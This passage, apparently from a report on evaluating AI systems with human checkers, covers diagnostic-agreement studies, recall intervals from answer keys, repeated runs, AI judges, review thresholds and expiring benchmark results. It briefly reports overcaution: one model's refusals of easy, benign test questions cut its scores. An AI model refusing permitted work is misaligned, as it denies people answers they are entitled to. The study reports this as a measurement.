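The agents caught most of the errors, including most of the scientist's own, such as naming the wrong data folder. But because the agents were checking code and settings, they overlooked some errors that the scientist noticed. In one case, the scientist asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that setting. The scientist then saw on a plot that the points still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and an agent found and fixed the fault in the program.

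These counts leave out errors that nobody caught, and they can't show what would have happened without the scientist. The agents might have caught some of the 57 errors later, or one of them, left uncaught, might have ruined a session. In each session, about a third or more of the corrections only cleared up a mistaken statement and required no fix. The audit is also imperfect, since two other AI models rechecked the chain of events behind each correction and confirmed 84% and 79% of them.

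### Agreement in virtual primary care

Many reports on AI in use give only the rate at which experts agree with it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Virtual Primary Care* (Zeltzer, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) is the largest example here, covering 102,059 online visits in the US. Before each visit, an AI asked the patient about 25 questions and listed up to five possible diagnoses. A clinician read the list, talked to the patient by text or video, and recorded a diagnosis. The clinician's diagnosis was on the AI's list 84.2% of the time and at the top 60.9% of the time.

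The 84.2% figure measures how often clinicians agreed with the AI, not how often the AI was right. Suppose the list contains the right diagnosis for 75 of 100 patients. If clinicians choose from it for 72 of those patients and for 12 of the other 25, they agree with the AI 84% of the time. Using agreement to measure accuracy would count the 12 shared mistakes as successes. Clinicians may also reject a correct diagnosis, which makes the AI look worse than it is.

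Seeing an AI's list of possible diagnoses can make doctors more likely to agree with it. In a randomised experiment, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, doctors who saw the list gave diagnoses that were on it 70.2% of the time, compared with 55.1% for doctors who didn't see it. When the list was wrong, doctors who saw it still gave diagnoses that were on it 56% of the time.

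Zeltzer and colleagues tested whether the treating clinicians agreed with the AI because they had seen its list of diagnoses. They asked three other clinicians to diagnose 220 of the patients without seeing the list. On average, these clinicians' diagnoses were on the list 85.7% of the time, so seeing the list probably doesn't explain most of the treating clinicians' agreement with it. In the 201 cases where at least two of the three agreed, their shared diagnosis matched the AI's first choice 64% of the time and the treating clinician's diagnosis 68% of the time.

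That is a better test, but it may be unfair to the treating clinicians. The three reviewers saw only the patient's answers to the AI. If a clinician changed the diagnosis because the patient mentioned something new during the visit, that change would count as a mistake when compared with the reviewers' answer. Most of the researchers also had financial ties to the company that runs the service.

The average also combines very different results for different illnesses. Clinicians' diagnoses were on the AI's list 98.9% of the time for bladder infections but only 32.9% of the time for asthma. Kueper (2023) points out in an editorial on the study, *Complexities and Questions Toward Artificial Intelligence for Diagnostic Support*, that eight common diagnoses made up 69% of the visits. The AI never suggested 12 of 71 less common diagnoses. The study also left out nearly 16,000 visits in which the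 clinician recorded a vague diagnosis or more than one, and these may have been among the hardest.

In a later study from the same research group, *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025) compared the AI's initial advice with doctors' final advice in urgent-care visits. The doctors had access to the AI's recommendations but may not have read them. Reviewers rated the AI's advice as optimal in 77.1% of 461 visits and the doctors' advice as optimal in 67.1%, according to a systematic review by Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues (2026), *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*.

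This fits the pattern in which a doctor's final decision is worse than the AI's advice, but the comparison was biased in the AI's favour. It left out visits where the AI had low confidence, where a doctor would probably have helped most, and the reviewers could tell which advice came from the AI. The doctors were better at avoiding unnecessary trips to the emergency department, while the AI more often picked up warning signs and followed guidelines.

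## How strong a claim an answer key supports

In the penetration-testing experiment, the AI ran alone only once, and the Boston emergency study had records from 76 patients. Tests this small could easily have come out differently. How far a score generalises depends mainly on how many problems were in the answer key and how many of them the AI missed.

### What 34 out of 40 shows

Suppose an AI lists the hazards of eight machines. The answer key has 40 problems, and the AI finds 34 of them, a recall of 85%. If the 40 are like a random sample of the problems it will meet in future, this formula gives an approximate 95% interval for its recall, where *p* is the share found and *n* is the number of problems in the key:

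(*p* + 2/*n* ± 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + 1/*n*²)) / (1 + 4/*n*)

The result is 71% to 93%, so the AI could be missing anywhere from 7% to 29% of such problems. Halving the width of this interval takes about four times as many problems. If the AI found 136 out of 160, for example, the interval would be 79% to 90%. The formula treats each problem as a separate piece of evidence, so the real uncertainty would be larger if most of the misses came from one unusual machine.

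Even a perfect score doesn't prove that an AI never misses a problem. An AI that misses 7% of problems still has about a 5% chance of finding all 40. The table shows the highest miss rate that remains plausible by this standard when the AI finds every problem in the key.

| Problems in the key, all found | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

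The first row matters when some problems are much worse than others. If only five of the 40 hazards could kill someone and the AI finds all five, that is weak evidence that it rarely misses deadly hazards.

### What the checker adds

An engineer now corrects the AI's list. She recovers four of its six misses and wrongly deletes one real hazard:

| | On the corrected list | Not on the corrected list | Total |
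|---|---|---|---|
| AI found it | 33 | 1 | 34 |
| AI missed it | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 37 | 3 | 40 |

Her net gain is 4 − 1 = 3 problems, which raises recall by 7.5 points to 92.5%. If she also cuts the false alarms from 16 to 9, that is a separate gain, and its value depends on how serious a false alarm is compared with a miss.

We have to compare the two lists problem by problem. If we treated 34 and 37 as scores on two unrelated sets of 40 problems, the 95% interval for the difference would run from a loss of 6 percentage points to a gain of 21. But 35 of the problems had the same result before and after she checked, and accounting for this narrows the interval to roughly −3 to +18. The totals also don't show which changes she made. They would be the same if she had recovered all six misses and deleted three real hazards, and in that case there would be good reason to stop her from deleting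 hazards.

Even the paired result is inconclusive, because she changed the outcome for only five problems. If each change were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least as uneven as four to one would happen 38% of the time. On this key, she would have to recover all six misses and delete nothing to bring that figure below the usual 5% threshold. With three times as many problems and the same rates, she would recover 12 and delete three, and the figure would be 3.5%.

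A better AI makes the test harder, because it leaves fewer misses for the engineer to recover. If the AI found 97% of hazards, the answer key would need 600 hazards to include 18 that the AI missed. At her current rates, she would recover 12 of those 18 but delete about 17 of the 582 real hazards the AI had found, so her checking would now make the list worse.

### Consistent and occasional misses

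An AI can give different answers each time it runs, so one run can't show that it consistently misses something. If the team runs it four more times on the same machines, it might miss three problems in all five runs and six others in about half of them, which still averages six misses per run. Only the three problems it misses every time support a claim about what this AI can't find.

The five lists merged would contain 37 of the 40 problems, as many as the engineer's corrected list. If the AI's other runs found three of the four problems she added, she contributed only one that rerunning the AI would not have found. But the merged list would need filtering, because each run also adds false alarms.

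Missing a problem in five runs out of five isn't conclusive either, because an AI that finds a problem 45% of the time will miss it in all five runs about 5% of the time. The team should also rerun the AI on the whole key, because it may miss some of the problems it found at first.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this kind of consistency in 18 AI models. Their 544 questions are easy for most people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. From those answers, the researchers calculated how often a model would succeed under stricter and looser rules:

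| | Right on one try | Right at least once in four tries | Right in all four tries | Right in all four tries on all four variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they got all 16 answers in a group right 86% of the time. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, that figure would be 61%. The actual figure is higher because a model's failures cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right.

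Rerunning the weakest model would help a lot if someone could pick out the right answer, but it would hardly help GPT-6.2 Astra, which makes nearly all of its remaining errors every time it is run. As models improve, rerunning them may therefore become a poorer substitute for a different kind of checker.

A second model may not be different enough from the first. On one variant of a question about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed at least once, and 78 of the 108 attempts failed. On the other three variants, the models failed only 11 times in total.

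People did best on questions about pictures (84% right) and worst on mathematics and rule-following (76%), while the models scored 83% and 98% in those categories. The people and the models answered partly different questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable, but it suggests that a person would have most to add on pictures. That person would still have to be selective, because individual people scored 91% on the questions that they and the models both answered, even after the researchers had removed those that people found hard.

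The researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the failure rates would be lower on everyday questions. Some failures were refusals rather than mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, which lowered its score on the strictest measure by 4.4 points. Changing the settings or the wording might fix a refusal without any expert.

### Why repeated runs don't make the sample bigger

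Five runs on 40 problems produce 200 results, but the sample is still only 40 problems, because repeat runs show nothing about how the AI would do on a new one. Putting 170 found out of 200 into the formula is therefore a mistake, and it shrinks the interval to 79% to 89%, which is too narrow.

The number of separate problems that would be equally informative is approximately:

total results / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

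Here *m* is the number of runs, and *ρ* measures how closely results for the same problem agree across runs, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (complete agreement). In the invented example, *ρ* is about 0.7, so the 200 results provide about as much information as 52 separate problems would, which is a gain of 12 problems for five times the computing.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, apply this principle to AI agents in business. They group repeated runs of a case instead of counting them as new cases, and do the same for cases that share a patient, customer or site. If a hospital tests an AI on 400 scans from 50 patients, its effective sample size is closer to 50 than to 400 when each patient's scans resemble one another.

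### Using AI to do some of the judging

A larger key takes more expert time, so researchers may want an AI to judge some of the findings. Statisticians have methods for checking whether that is safe.

The *alternative annotator test* checks whether an AI could replace one member of a panel of at least three experts who judge the same items. The researcher sets one expert aside, measures how well that expert and the AI each agree with the others, and repeats this for every expert. The AI passes if it does about as well as the expert set aside in at least half of these comparisons. Because the AI costs less than an expert, the researcher allows it to do somewhat worse, by a margin set in advance.

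An AI that passes agrees with the panel about as often as the panel's own members do. It might still miss the same things they miss. Passing also doesn't show that the experts have nothing to add, because two judges can agree with a panel equally often and be wrong on different items.

Another method, *prediction-powered inference*, uses a small sample of expert judgements to correct a large number of AI ones. Suppose an AI judges 2,000 reported hazards and calls 70% of them real. An expert judges a random 100 without seeing the AI's verdicts. She rejects 12 that the AI accepted and accepts four that it rejected, so the AI's rate was eight points too high in the sample. The corrected estimate is:

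70% − (12% − 4%) = 62%

The 95% interval is about 54% to 70%. The expert's 100 judgements alone would give about 52% to 72%, so the AI's 2,000 judgements narrow the interval only a little. They would help more if the AI disagreed with her less often. The method assumes that the expert is right, and it corrects only the overall rate, without showing which of the AI's other 1,900 judgements are wrong.

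### How much review a target requires

A manager might instead choose a level of reliability and work out how much human review that requires. Chatrath and colleagues have a procedure for this, READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), which they tried on 16 AI systems and 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan.

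Each system gave a verdict and its confidence as a percentage. A rule accepted the verdict if the confidence was above a threshold and otherwise sent the case to a clinician. The researchers chose each system's threshold using half of the cases, then tested it unchanged on the other half. To qualify, the system and clinician together had to be right at least 76% of the time, even at the lower end of the estimate's range.

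GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases by itself and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. Yet GPT-5.4 needed a clinician to review 39.2% of its cases to qualify, and Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to when it was wrong. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases + share reviewed × clinicians' accuracy

For Sonnet 5, this is 0.704 × 0.838 + 0.296 × 0.90 ≈ 0.856. GPT-5.4 was right in only about 78% of the cases the rule accepted.

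The 10-point difference in review is only approximate. Both systems ended up well above the target, partly because the researchers added a safety margin and partly because a system that gives only a few confidence levels has few thresholds to choose from. Qwen-3.7-Plus matched MiniMax-M3 in accuracy and had a more informative confidence score, but it needed 61.9% review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, because its nearest usable threshold overshot the target by more.

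With 10.9% review, another system, GLM-5.2, had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, just above the target. It still failed because the lower end of the range, 72.5%, was below the target.

The larger weakness is that no clinician reviewed any cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that clinicians would be right 90% of the time. On that assumption, the most accurate policy is to send them every case, so the AI saves their time but doesn't improve on their accuracy, and the study isn't evidence of complementarity. Clinicians might also do worse on the cases the AI found hard, as the crowd workers did in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. Sonnet 5's threshold would still qualify if clinicians were right in 68% of reviewed cases, but GPT-5.4's would require just over 80%.

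### Why claims expire

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. In July 2025, the best model solved 6.3% of Tier 4, according to *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese article *GPT-6 Astra Has Arrived* (Li, 2026). A mathematician who could solve a quarter of these problems could have added a lot to the 2025 model's answers but almost nothing to GPT-6 Astra's.

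The two scores come from different answer keys. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a revision in June 2026 corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. This made a large difference to some models' scores. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old key, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and 58.5% on the new one, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. Some of the AI's apparent misses were therefore probably mistakes in the key. But a difference of about 20 points can't explain a rise of 91 points.

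Test conditions also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 the group let models use ten times as much text per problem, because models kept reaching the limit. The tools and the number of attempts also affect the score. GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in a run with web search and six in a run with Epoch AI's usual tools. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that it solved eight different problems across the two runs.

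The claim that AI can't solve these problems is incomplete without the model, the date, the tools it could use and the version of the problems tested. Many of the experiments on expert checking used GPT-4 or older systems, and their results need the same details.

A newer or larger model isn't always better at a given task. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 did worse than the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, largely because it refused more often. An upgrade could therefore bring back failures that an organisation had stopped checking for.

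### Stating the claim

A complete claim about the invented AI and engineer would contain these details:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and date | Model X, version 3, December 2026 |
| Tools and runs | standard prompt, no web search, five runs |
| Task | listing the hazards of eight packaging machines |
| Answer key | 40 hazards, agreed by three engineers who hadn't seen the AI's list |
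| AI alone, first run | 34 found (85%, interval 71% to 93%), 16 false alarms |
| Misses over five runs | three in every run, six in some runs |
| Checker | one engineer, correcting the list from the first run |
| Effect of checking | four recovered, one deleted, a gain of 7.5 points (interval −3 to +18), and seven fewer false alarms |

The engineer removed false alarms. She may also have improved recall, but the test was too small to be sure. The test doesn't support the claim that AI needs an engineer, because it involved one engineer and one version of one model, and five runs of the AI found as many hazards as she and the AI did together.

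Some changes call for a new test, while others require only a new calculation from saved results:

- **The model, prompt, tools or computing budget changes.** Run the AI again and have the expert check the new output. If the team chose the new prompt by looking at its results on the old key, it needs new problems too.
- **The cases change.** A new type of machine or scanner can alter the results even if the AI stays the same, as when Google's mammogram system needed a new threshold in London.
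- **The checkers change, or have less time.** Repeat the checking, using the AI's saved lists if nothing else has changed.
- **Someone finds a mistake in the key, or an accident reveals a new hazard.** Correct the key and score the saved lists again.
- **The cost of a miss or the required reliability changes.** Recalculate from the existing scores.
- **The AI starts flagging many more or fewer problems, or experts start rejecting many more or fewer of them.** Score a fresh sample of its work to find out why.
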